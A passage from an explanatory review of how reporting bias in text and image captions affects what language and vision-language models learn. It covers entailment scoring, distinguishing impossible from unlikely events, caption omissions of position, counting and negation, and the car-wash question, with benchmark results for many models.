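The proof requires exact probabilities, but most pairs of sentences never appear together, even in a huge corpus. The researchers estimated that simple counting would need about 10 billion sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3, and 10 million times as much for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a pair it has never seen, but the formula also depends on *p*(*yy*), the probability of a sentence appearing twice in a row. People so rarely repeat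 a sentence that training does little to make a model's estimate of *p*(*yy*) accurate.

### People repeat themselves

Two years later, Merrill and colleagues tested the formula on real language models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They took the logarithm of each side and subtracted the right from the left. In theory, the result should be near zero for entailments and higher for other pairs.

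On four large entailment tests, the scores distinguished entailments from other pairs better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. Entailments scored higher, meaning that the models gave a sentence a higher probability when the previous sentence entailed it. This reversed pattern was generally stronger in models that predicted text better. The theory worked better on some artificial examples, such as "I saw James", which entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia".

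The reason may be that people are more redundant than the theory allows. About 44% of the redundant sentences that Merrill and colleagues found in books, reviews and other text were repetitions. One Yelp reviewer complained about a lemon in a beer, then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. After describing watery oysters that tasted of salt water, a reviewer wrote, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

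Merrill and colleagues first considered whether people repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. They adjusted the formula to allow for this, but the signal was still reversed. They found a second account more promising. If a speaker has just explained why *y* is true, the listener can understand *y* with little effort, which could make the speaker more likely to say it even though it adds nothing new. They called this account preliminary, and it doesn't fully explain why some artificial examples followed the original theory.

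The reversal might also come partly from the tests and the models. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. MultiNLI, one of the four tests here, showed a similar pattern. Language models tend to copy words from earlier in the text, so they may give entailed hypotheses a high probability because they repeat words from the premise. Merrill and colleagues compared their results with a method based on sentence length, but that doesn't rule out an effect of shared words. They acknowledged that errors in the models' probabilities could in principle explain the reversal.

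If the reversal does reflect how people write, the idea that writers leave the obvious unsaid needs some qualification. Redundant sentences are still rare, so writers mostly add something new. But there are far more new things to say than conclusions to draw, so any particular new sentence can be less likely than an obvious conclusion. A rule that treats the absence of a sentence as evidence of entailment will fail on texts where writers tend to summarize.

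This redundancy gives a model direct examples of conclusions next to the evidence for them. It helps less with the unstated facts that concerned Gordon and Van Durme. For example, a restaurant reviewer may sum up several complaints about the oysters but has no reason to mention breathing during the meal.

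## Telling impossible events from unlikely ones

Restaurant reviewers don't mention breathing, because everyone does it, or forks eating diners, because that can't happen. They also leave out many events that could happen but almost never do. All three kinds of event have a count of zero, so a model that learns from text needs some other way to tell them apart.

Porada, Suleman and Cheung (2019), in *Can a Gorilla Ride a Camel?*, give the example of camel riding. A large corpus will contain descriptions of people riding camels, but probably none of a gorilla or a lake riding one, even though only the lake would be unable to.

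An impossible event can have a higher count than a possible one. Porada and colleagues quote search engine results from 2010 in which "carrot laugh" appeared 855 times and "manservant laugh" not at all. They note that some, but not all, of the carrot results were false hits.

The identity "mentions = real occurrences × reporting rate" can account for how rarely texts mention manservants laughing, since manservants do laugh but hardly anyone reports it. It can't account for the hundreds of mentions of carrots laughing, because carrots have never laughed, and zero occurrences multiplied by any reporting rate is still zero. The genuine hits presumably come from stories and jokes, which describe events that never took place.

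### Learning what is possible from Wikipedia

Porada and colleagues tested BERT on 3,062 events that other researchers had labelled as physically plausible, such as a gorilla riding a camel, or implausible, such as a bottle containing an elephant. About half the events were plausible.

After training on some of the labelled events, BERT labelled 89% of the rest correctly. The best earlier method got 76%, even though it also used hand-entered facts about the objects. But the events use only 150 verbs, so BERT had seen each test verb an average of 18 times in the labelled training events.

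The harder test gave BERT no labels. The researchers used 6 million different events from Wikipedia as plausible examples and made implausible ones by combining random words. After training on these, BERT got only 63% right, when guessing would get 50%. In 78% of its errors, it accepted an implausible event. One likely reason is that random words mostly make obvious nonsense, which is easy to reject. A bottle containing an elephant is harder to reject, because bottles do contain things and the only problem is the elephant's size.

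### Laptops that buy teachers

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested language models on pairs of sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A model got a pair right if it gave the plausible sentence a higher probability. Both sentences contain the same words, so a preference for common words doesn't help.

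In other pairs, the odd event was merely unlikely. The table shows how often each model chose the plausible sentence, with an example of the odd event at the top of each column:

| | Laptop buys teacher (impossible) | Actor wins battle (unlikely) | Criminal arrests cop (unlikely) | Boy tutors nanny (unlikely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 97% | 93% | 89% | 84% |
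| RoBERTa | 98% | 91% | 79% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 86% | 89% | 77% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 89% | 82% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 88% | 84% | 74% |

Every model did best on the impossible events. The perfect human score on these is slightly inflated, because the researchers excluded raters who didn't clearly distinguish the two kinds of sentence. In another test of seven models, the larger ones did better on pairs like the one about the boy and the nanny, but even the largest, MPT, did worse than people.

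Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation. Writers over-report unlikely events, so a model may predict them about as often as likely ones. Impossible events get a low probability because they are nearly absent from text. One error fits this explanation well. Four of the five models gave a higher probability to a tour guide chasing a lion than to a lion chasing a tour guide, and only the first would make the news. But the researchers didn't count how often such events appear in text, and other errors, such as a trainee teaching a craftsman, don't seem especially newsworthy.

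People also saw less difference between the two sentences in the unlikely pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of the two sentences differed by an average of 0.38 for the nanny pairs, compared with 0.78 for the laptop pairs. This probably doesn't fully explain the models' lower accuracy on unlikely pairs, because they averaged only 85% on the cop-and-criminal pairs, where the ratings differed by 0.76. However, there were only 38 of those pairs.

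The high scores on impossible events may also depend less on knowledge of the world than they seem to. The verb "buy" normally needs a living subject, a requirement linguists call a selectional restriction, and a model can learn from ordinary text which nouns appear in that position. Kauf and colleagues recommend testing impossible events that don't break a selectional restriction, such as getting 12 heads from 10 coin tosses.

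### The brake and the explorer

In the laptop pairs, the possible event was always the typical one too, so a model that had learned what is typical, but nothing about what is possible, could have got them all right. In some popular tests of common sense, the wrong answers are mostly things that could happen, so these tests barely test whether a model can recognize impossible events.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separated possibility from typicality and relatedness, which usually accompany it. Relatedness is how closely a word's meaning is connected with the words before it.

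The sentence "The car was given a parking ticket by the …" describes an unlikely event if it ends with "explorer" and an impossible one if it ends with "brake", but "brake" is more closely related to "car". In English pairs of this kind, where the impossible ending is the more closely related one, every model gave a higher probability to the impossible ending more than half of the time.

Relatedness is a surface cue, and usually a helpful one, because writers tend to stick to a topic and words on the same topic often appear together. The cue matters more when the text doesn't describe the event itself. Probably nobody had written about an explorer or a brake handing out parking tickets before psychologists wrote test sentences about them, so a model has to judge both events from other clues.

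Related words influence people's expectations too. Michaelov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read about someone visiting an art museum and waiting in a long "painting" or a long "toothbrush". Neither word makes sense there, but "painting" was closer to what readers expected.

The full test used 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs for each comparison. The paper's text gives 35 models, but its English results list 40, all base models. The table illustrates the six comparisons between a possible and an impossible ending with another test sentence, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …". The averages are calculated from the published scores.

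| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 86% | 93% | 98% |
| patient (atypical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| patient (atypical, related) | medication (related) | 69% | 75% | 79% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68% | 78% | 85% |
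| guest (atypical, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17% | 32% | 43% |

Models average 99% on choices like "doctor" or "stamp", where typicality and relatedness both favor the correct answer, "doctor". The average falls to 32% when the choice is between "guest", which is possible, and "medication", which is not. A test made up only of the first kind of item would make models appear to have almost mastered the difference between possible and impossible events.

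When both endings were related to the sentence, or neither was, the models still chose the possible one about three-quarters of the time, even though it was atypical. Possibility, or something correlated with it, therefore affected their predictions, but relatedness usually had a stronger effect.

The Mandarin results were similar. The sentences in each pair differed in their verb, with a student either hanging up a maths problem (possible but unrelated) or baffling it (impossible but related). Scores on these pairs ranged from 22% to 50%.

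The two endings are different words, so word frequency also affects the comparison. In a statistical analysis of the English results, models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common. Relatedness and typicality still made a difference after Michaelov and colleagues accounted for frequency, but removing frequency from the analysis weakened the fit more than removing either of the other two.

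### Does the cue fade in larger models?

Michaelov and colleagues also tested ten sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies its developers had saved at different points during training. On the other comparisons, scores generally rose during training and the largest models finished highest. But on pairs like the guest and the medication, no model learned to do better than chance.

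Before training, the smallest Pythia model chose the possible ending about 45% of the time in both the doctor-or-medication and the guest-or-medication comparisons, which is close to chance. Training raised its score to 61% on the first, where the cues favored the possible ending, and lowered it to 30% on the second, where relatedness favored the impossible one.

Newer models weren't necessarily better. Gemma 2 9B had the lowest score on the hardest English comparison, at 17%, while the older Gemma 7B scored 41%. Michaelov and colleagues concluded that more training data is unlikely to solve the problem and may make it worse.

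That prediction goes well beyond the evidence. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes today's models as having more than a trillion. In the colour tests, only the largest GPT-3 model began to move away from the misleading text counts. The same could happen with relatedness, but these results can't show whether it does.

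### What the probability leaves out

As with completions of "The person is", the probability a model assigns to a sentence isn't a judgement about the world. A model could represent that brakes can't write tickets and still assign a higher probability to "brake" in a sentence about a car.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested this by looking inside the models. They started with sentences such as those about cooling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable, because yesterday isn't the kind of thing that can cool a drink). An earlier study had estimated that the four kinds of sentence were about equally common in text, so a model was unlikely to be able to tell them apart by frequency alone.

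A model turns each sentence into long lists of numbers, called its internal state. To find the difference between, say, improbable and impossible, Lepori and colleagues did the following:

1. Record the model's internal state at the full stop of each sentence in a pair.
2. Subtract one state from the other.
3. Average these differences over many pairs, which gives a single direction.
4. For a new pair, check which sentence's internal state lies further along that direction.

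In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method classified sentences at least as well as probability did. Brown University puts its accuracy at roughly 85% even for similar categories, such as improbable and impossible. It also worked on pairs from the same source as the brake and explorer examples, where relatedness favours the wrong answer and probability was "systematically misled".

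This weakens Michaelov and colleagues' suggestion that models may rely on typicality and relatedness instead of knowledge of the world. The internal method worked even in Gemma 2 9B, which did worst on their hardest comparison, so the model's internal states contained a distinction that its predictions did not fully reflect.

The new tests also covered more kinds of impossibility. All the impossible sentences in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* involve lifeless things doing what only living things can do, which Lepori and colleagues class as inconceivable. Their own examples include physical and biological limits. The table compares people's answers about what someone could do with two estimates based on Gemma 2 9B:

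| Event | People who said it was possible | Estimate from internal states | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The estimates from sentence probability hardly change between five hours and five years, while those from internal states fall along with people's answers. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, and the comparison isn't quite even. They fitted both estimates to people's answers about other events, but the one from internal states used three numbers for each sentence and the one from sentence probability used one.

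The distinction between improbable and impossible events was also the last to appear during a model's training. Children have trouble with it too, and younger ones often can't make it.

A model can encode a distinction without using it, so Lepori and colleagues added the directions to two models' internal states as the models generated text. Gemma 2 2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon". When the researchers pushed it towards impossible events, its continuations included "new song" and "snake". The directions therefore affect what a model writes, but imprecisely. The same push made Gemma describe measuring furniture with a "laser", which is possible.

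### Asking the model

Models that follow instructions can answer a direct question about whether something is plausible. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested this on three 7-billion-parameter models, using the earlier sentence pairs. The results depended heavily on the model and the question.

When asked which of two sentences was more plausible, Mistral got 84% of pairs like the boy and the nanny right, compared with 73% when its sentence probabilities were used instead. When asked about one sentence at a time, it said yes to the plausible sentence and no to the other in only 46% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The other two models, Falcon and MPT, did no better than chance on any question, although their probabilities showed that they had learned a lot about which events are plausible, so a wrong answer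 to a direct question was weak evidence that these small models lacked the knowledge.

Stronger models do better when asked for a judgment. *Uncovering Autoregressive LLM Knowledge of Thematic Fit in Event Representation* (2024) had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.2, score how well a participant suits a role in an event. The two OpenAI models set new records on the task, and step-by-step reasoning helped. But the task again measures typicality, so it doesn't separate unlikely events from impossible ones. An explorer and a brake are both poor fits for the role of giving out parking tickets, though only the explorer could do it.

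*STRIVE* (2026) uses finer grades of fit but also doesn't separate impossible events from unlikely ones. For catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field, a goalie is the best fit, followed by a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina. The last two count as implausible, though either could catch the ball.

Nobody seems to have published the answers of leading 2026 models to direct questions about the brake and the explorer. They would probably get nearly all of them right, since the question draws attention to what is possible. It is harder for a model to notice an impossibility that nobody has asked about. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models, and all of them often missed physically impossible premises hidden among details for a calculation, even though they had the knowledge to reject them.

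## What image captions leave out

Reporting bias can also affect vision-language models, which train on images paired with text. A photograph shows many things that nobody would bother to write down, but these models learn to connect images with text largely from captions, and people are selective when they write captions too.

*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015), an early account of the problem, separates "what's in the image" from "what's worth saying". In its examples, people described a Vespa as yellow but not a bunch of yellow bananas, and mentioned a bicycle in one photo but left one out of another, where it hardly mattered to the scene.

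COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, has both captions and lists of the objects in each picture, so researchers could measure how much people left out. They compared the captions with the lists for 73 kinds of object. The captions mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared.

Misra and colleagues then trained an image classifier on the captions, but had it split each prediction into parts:

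P(mentioned) = P(present) × P(mentioned if present) + P(absent) × P(mentioned if absent)

A reporting rate can be applied to a single photo. Suppose a bicycle is 90% likely to be in the picture, people would mention it 30% of the time if it were, and nobody mentions bicycles that aren't there (invented figures). The chance of a mention is then 27%. An ordinary classifier trained on captions learns only the 27%, which suggests that there is no bicycle.

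The split classifier's estimates of presence scored 66.8 on a 100-point measure of how well a classifier ranks photos that contain an object above those that don't. An ordinary classifier scored 63.7 when trained on the captions and 76.3 when trained on the true object lists, so the split classifier closed about a quarter of the gap. It's hard to close much more of it this way, because when a caption doesn't mention a bicycle, the photo may not contain one or the writer may have found it uninteresting, and there's no way to tell which from the captions alone.

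### A cat and a dog

Captions cover the objects in a picture best. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath and colleagues studied four kinds of information that they expected people to omit much more often: where things are, how many there are, what is missing, and what happens before or after the moment shown.

Most people would caption a photo of a cat to the left of a dog "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" is also true, but it gives more detail than most readers need and suggests that the position matters. It also doesn't specify whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's. When people do mention position, they usually start with the smaller or more movable thing, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster".

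The other omissions have similar explanations. People wouldn't normally caption the picture of the cat and dog "there are no parrots". For a picture of six cats, "a group of cats" is usually enough and saves the writer from counting. If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to add that the ball will fall. When events are less predictable, the writer may not know what happened next.

What is worth mentioning depends on what the reader wants to know, which linguists call the question under discussion. If the writer has just adopted the cat, its position may be worth mentioning. *Absence is Presence* (2026) supplies such a question by asking models to describe only absences that matter for safety, such as a missing helmet on a building site.

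### How often captions include the information

Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of captions for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They then read 100 matches of each kind from each collection to estimate how many described something visible in the picture. "Jeans under $25", for example, doesn't count as a description of position. These are the estimated shares of captions:

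| Collection | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

LAION consists of about two billion web images and the short descriptions that websites attach to them. Crowd workers wrote COCO's captions. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are open vision-language models, and much of LLaVA's training text came from GPT-4.

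The figures are probably too low because the keyword lists were short. The search for position used only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", so it missed "behind" and "next to". The search for negation missed "no" and "without". Even so, the contrast with colour is large, since "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions.

If few captions mention something, that doesn't necessarily mean people leave it out, since few pictures may show it. A photo of one shoe has nothing to count, for example, and Kamath and colleagues noticed that few COCO pictures show more than two of the same object. This hardly matters for negation, because every picture lacks many things that a caption could mention. Even 0.1% of LAION is about two million captions, which might be enough for a model to learn from.

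### Four tests

To find out whether models had learned these things anyway, Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing tests. In each one, a model has to choose the right description of an image:

- **Position:** 412 photos of two household objects, one of them on, under, left of or right of the other.
- **Counting:** 507 pictures of between two and ten objects.
- **Negation:** 800 pictures of an object, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a table that is not red", only one of which is true.
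- **Before or after:** 200 pictures, each with one caption that places it before an event and one that places it after.

The table shows some of the scores:

| Model | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 11.1% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenCLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| OpenCLIP, large (ViT-H/14) | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
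| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 92.3% | 42.0% | 83.5% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, matches images with captions and was trained on LAION. It did little better than guessing on position and much worse than guessing on negation.

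For a picture of a round, red, wooden table, the four captions might describe it as not round, not red, not wooden and not metal. Only the last is true. A model that ignores "not" matches the picture to a quality the table has, so it picks one of the three false captions. Every item is therefore cue-inconsistent, and a model that recognised every quality but ignored every "not" would score zero. Kamath and colleagues found that OpenCLIP behaved almost exactly like this. It got the negated captions right on the pictures where it failed to recognise the quality being negated.

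Two things weaken the apparent link between the training captions and the scores. OpenCLIP did best, relative to guessing, on counting, which LAION's captions mention most, but the counting pictures came from LAION, so OpenCLIP may have trained on them. Molmo also beat LLaVA on position and on before and after, although Molmo's training data had a smaller share of each.

Molmo also trained on coordinates that mark where objects are, which a keyword search can't find. Both models contain a language model that had already learned words like "before" and "not" from ordinary text. The language model seems to matter a lot, since two versions of Molmo with different language models but the same image training data scored 75.5% and 87.6% on position.

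### Does scale help?

The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on results from 32 versions of OpenCLIP, which differ in model size, the number of image-caption pairs in the training data (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and the number of examples processed during training (3 to 34 billion). For each test, Kamath and colleagues plotted the models' error rates against the computing power used to train them and fitted a curve.

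For comparison, they did the same with ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photo. Errors on ImageNet fell steeply as computing power increased. Errors on position and time order didn't fall at all, and errors on negation fell very slightly, to about 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The ImageNet results alone would have suggested that scaling was working well.

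Kamath and colleagues describe this as proof that scale alone can't solve the problem, though they acknowledge that such curves can fail at much larger scales. The curves are good evidence about OpenCLIP, but it is less clear that reporting bias keeps them flat.

One reason is that OpenCLIP trains by matching images to captions within a batch. If only one caption in the batch mentions a cat and a dog, the model can match it to the right picture without using the words "left of". Training therefore does little to teach the model about position, even when the caption includes it. Kamath and colleagues make this point in an appendix, and some other researchers consider it the main cause of such failures. More of the same training wouldn't remove the shortcut, so flat curves are consistent with either explanation.

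Other kinds of model don't all show the same pattern. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.7% on position, compared with 37.6% for the smaller one, but on the other three tests it gained at most two points or did worse. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models from seven families on negated questions and found that accuracy first fell and then rose as models got larger. Small models may be close to guessing, while medium-sized ones may recognise the picture but ignore "not", and so answer wrongly. As in the colour tests, poor results from smaller models don't rule out improvement in larger ones.

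The evidence about other languages is weaker still. Kamath and colleagues tested a version of the small OpenCLIP trained on data that included captions translated into English from other languages. It scored lower than the original on position (27.4%), "before" and "after" (51.5%), and especially counting (23.3%, down from 43.4%). They concluded that speakers of all languages omit this information.

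But a shortage of numbers in the added captions wouldn't obviously make a model so much worse at counting, so something else about the training probably differed. The translated version scored higher on negation, 15.5% against 11.5%, but a model that ignores "not" can raise its score just by getting worse at recognising qualities. Counting the position words and numbers in the translated captions would have been a more direct test.

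### Asking people for what they leave out

If people omit information because nobody has asked for it, asking should bring it back. Kamath and colleagues gave online workers the same 100 COCO photos with one of four sets of instructions. Three came from existing projects, and the researchers wrote the fourth to ask for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind:

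| Instructions | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (used for Molmo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Comparing captions of the same pictures gives the paper's strongest evidence for reporting bias, because the differences must come from the instructions or the workers. People were clearly able to describe absences and earlier or later events, but seldom did so unless asked. LLaVA's and PixMo's instructions called for positions and counts, and the increase was mainly in mentions of these.

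The comparison with COCO exaggerates the gain for before and after. COCO's caption writers were told not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, so its 2% doesn't show how often people would do so without that instruction. The result for negation doesn't have this problem.

Longer captions alone didn't fill the gaps, because people used the extra space for more of the kinds of detail they already tended to give. When Kamath and colleagues kept COCO's instructions but required at least 50 words, 10 of 50 captions mentioned position and 25 mentioned a number, but none contained a negation or anything about before and after.

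Instructions also matter when a machine writes the captions, but they work less reliably. LLaVA's developers asked GPT-4 for counts and positions, and the relevant keywords became more common, but many of the descriptions were wrong, such as "left of" for something on the right. *CaptionQA* (2025) checks whether a caption contains enough information to answer questions about the image. Short machine-written captions left 74.2% of questions about position in natural images unanswerable. More structured prompts, which hinted at what to include, gave worse results than simply asking for a long caption, because the models invented details. Unlike a person, who can look and count, a model that is bad at counting may respond to a request for counts by adding wrong numbers to the next model's training data.

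Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to train a large model on captions written to their instructions. Instead, they trained LLaVA-1.5 13B further on about 26,000 examples, of which 39% involved counting, the same share as in the captions they had collected. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training the original model on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data, of which 6.9% involved counting, raised its score to 50.7%.

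The 3.7-point difference is about 19 pictures out of 507. The extra examples also came from an existing set of counting questions, not from the new captions. So the experiment shows that training on counting questions slightly improves counting, but it doesn't yet show that better captions would make a better model.

### Newer models on position and counting

The best closed models that Kamath and colleagues tested date from 2024. Their developers haven't published what they were trained on, so the models' high scores on position could come from scale, from data collected to fill the gap, or both.

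Newer models have almost solved the position test. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports scores of 99.5% for GPT-5 and 99.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B on What'sUp, the source of the photos of household objects. Qwen3-VL-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 98.7%, while the older and larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 92.9%. Model size can't explain that result, which suggests that changes in data or training made the difference. Kamath and colleagues had recommended roughly that kind of change.

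The photos in that test show only two objects. On ordinary indoor scenes, where the model had to choose among six relations, GPT-5 scored 87.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 76.0%. Left and right, which Kamath and colleagues found hardest, are still difficult. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 got 76% of "left of" items and 83% of "right of" items correct, compared with 93% for "in front of".

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested newer models on harder questions about position in three dimensions. In one computer-generated scene, models had to judge whether a cube would fit between a cylinder and a sphere. The cube looks more than twice as wide as the gap, but only because it is closer to the camera. Using little reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it wouldn't fit.

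What looks true in the flat picture is true in half of Dan's items (cue-consistent) and false in the other half (cue-inconsistent). On the medium-difficulty items, GPT-5.5 got 96.0% of the cue-consistent half right and 61.0% of the cue-inconsistent half. When the models received the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation instead of the picture, they got 99% to 100% right. So these models can reason about position but have trouble working out the layout of a scene from a picture. The misleading cue comes from perspective, not from what people write, so better captions might not remove it.

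Counting scores vary a lot with the pictures. In Jia, Geng and colleagues' *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), models gave the exact number of objects in photos containing 2 to 10, and in photos containing 8 to 80:

| Model | 2 to 10 objects | 8 to 80 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 24.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58.9% | 14.0% |

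Three of these models scored lower on small numbers than the 90.9% GPT-4o got in Kamath and colleagues' test. But GPT-4o could "hardly count beyond 5" on another test, described in *BabyVLM-V2* (2025). Kamath and colleagues' test may be unusually easy because of its own reporting bias. Its pictures came from web captions that gave a number, such as "three light bulbs", and objects whose number people choose to mention are likely to be prominent and easy to count.

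### Newer models on what isn't there

Negation remains the weakest of the four skills, but some of the failure comes from how models interpret the question. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 2.17% on one set of chest X-ray questions with negated answer options, and 57.20% with an added instruction. An instruction can't teach a model to read X-rays, so GPT-4o must already have been able to recognise many of the right answers.

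*Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) had models look at several questions of the same form, such as "Which X is not Y?", and write themselves one sentence of advice on answering them. On NegVQA's two-choice questions, this raised InternVL3-8B's score from 65.1% to 79.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 70.6% to 75.5%.

Yoon and colleagues also negated questions about pictures, and their results are another reason to doubt that captions explain every failure. On two sets of questions such as "What is not the color of the clean shirt?", GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the answer it had given without the "not" 39% and 43% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 26% and 31% of the time. Both models did this more often, on average, on questions without pictures. The questions with and without pictures weren't matched, but if the shortage of negation in captions were the main cause,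 we would expect more repeated answers on questions with pictures.

Models also miss absences when the question is a simple one about whether something is visible. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited real photos to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible, and asked the same question about the original photos:

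| | Original photos | Photos with the part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% |
| People | 100% | 97.6% |

All nine models scored at least 94% on the original photos, but none scored above 70.1% on the edited ones. A test limited to recognising what was in ordinary photos would have rated them all as nearly perfect.

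## Everyday questions with an unstated requirement

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues report in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

Reporting bias could explain why a language model would advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away. People often write that short trips are for walking, but hardly ever that the car must be at the car wash, because every reader knows it. "50 metres" would then be a surface cue for "walk". But text also reflects the requirement indirectly, since people presumably write about driving to a car wash far more often than about walking to one. It is therefore unclear which answer the text as a whole favours.

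In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times for Opper, a company that connects customers to many models. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Five models answered "drive" in all ten runs, 33 in none, and 15 in some. "Drive" was the answer in 106 of the 530 runs, or 20%.

A right answer didn't always mean that a model had accounted for the requirement. In an initial trial, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but chose walking.

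Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said "drive". Some of the others may have answered carelessly, but the question is also odd because it implies that walking and driving are both sensible. A cooperative reader might therefore assume that the car is already there.

Results also depend on which models are polled. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll, recorded 12 of 34 votes for driving, and another Opper poll recorded 15 of 29. The question was famous by then, so newer models could have learned the answer from the web.

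### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test on seven open models. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and had the models answer immediately, without reasoning first. The score for each question was

*s* = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car as a requirement would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance, with no dependence on how far away it was.

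None of the models behaved like this. Their car-wash scores fell with distance much as their coffee-shop scores did, but were lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. For six of the seven, this difference was too small to outweigh a short distance, so they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car affected their answers, but only as one consideration among others.

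The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six wordings of the question at 100 metres. But even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it favoured walking only weakly, with a score of 0.9. The car wash shifted its scores towards driving by 2.5 on average, which would lower that 0.9 to −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 for driving. In Wunderlich's test, with a different wording and a written reason, the same model answered "drive" in only one of ten runs.

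### Taking the requirement away

A model biased toward answering "drive" would also get the car-wash question right. The bias would show if the person were going to the car wash to buy a gift card, because then walking is fine.

Li and colleagues therefore wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday questions in two versions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, the edit changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the answer to each version. The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the more cautious action, such as driving:

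| | Requirement present (should be 100%) | Requirement absent (should be 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

The human figures are a little flattering, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the questions.

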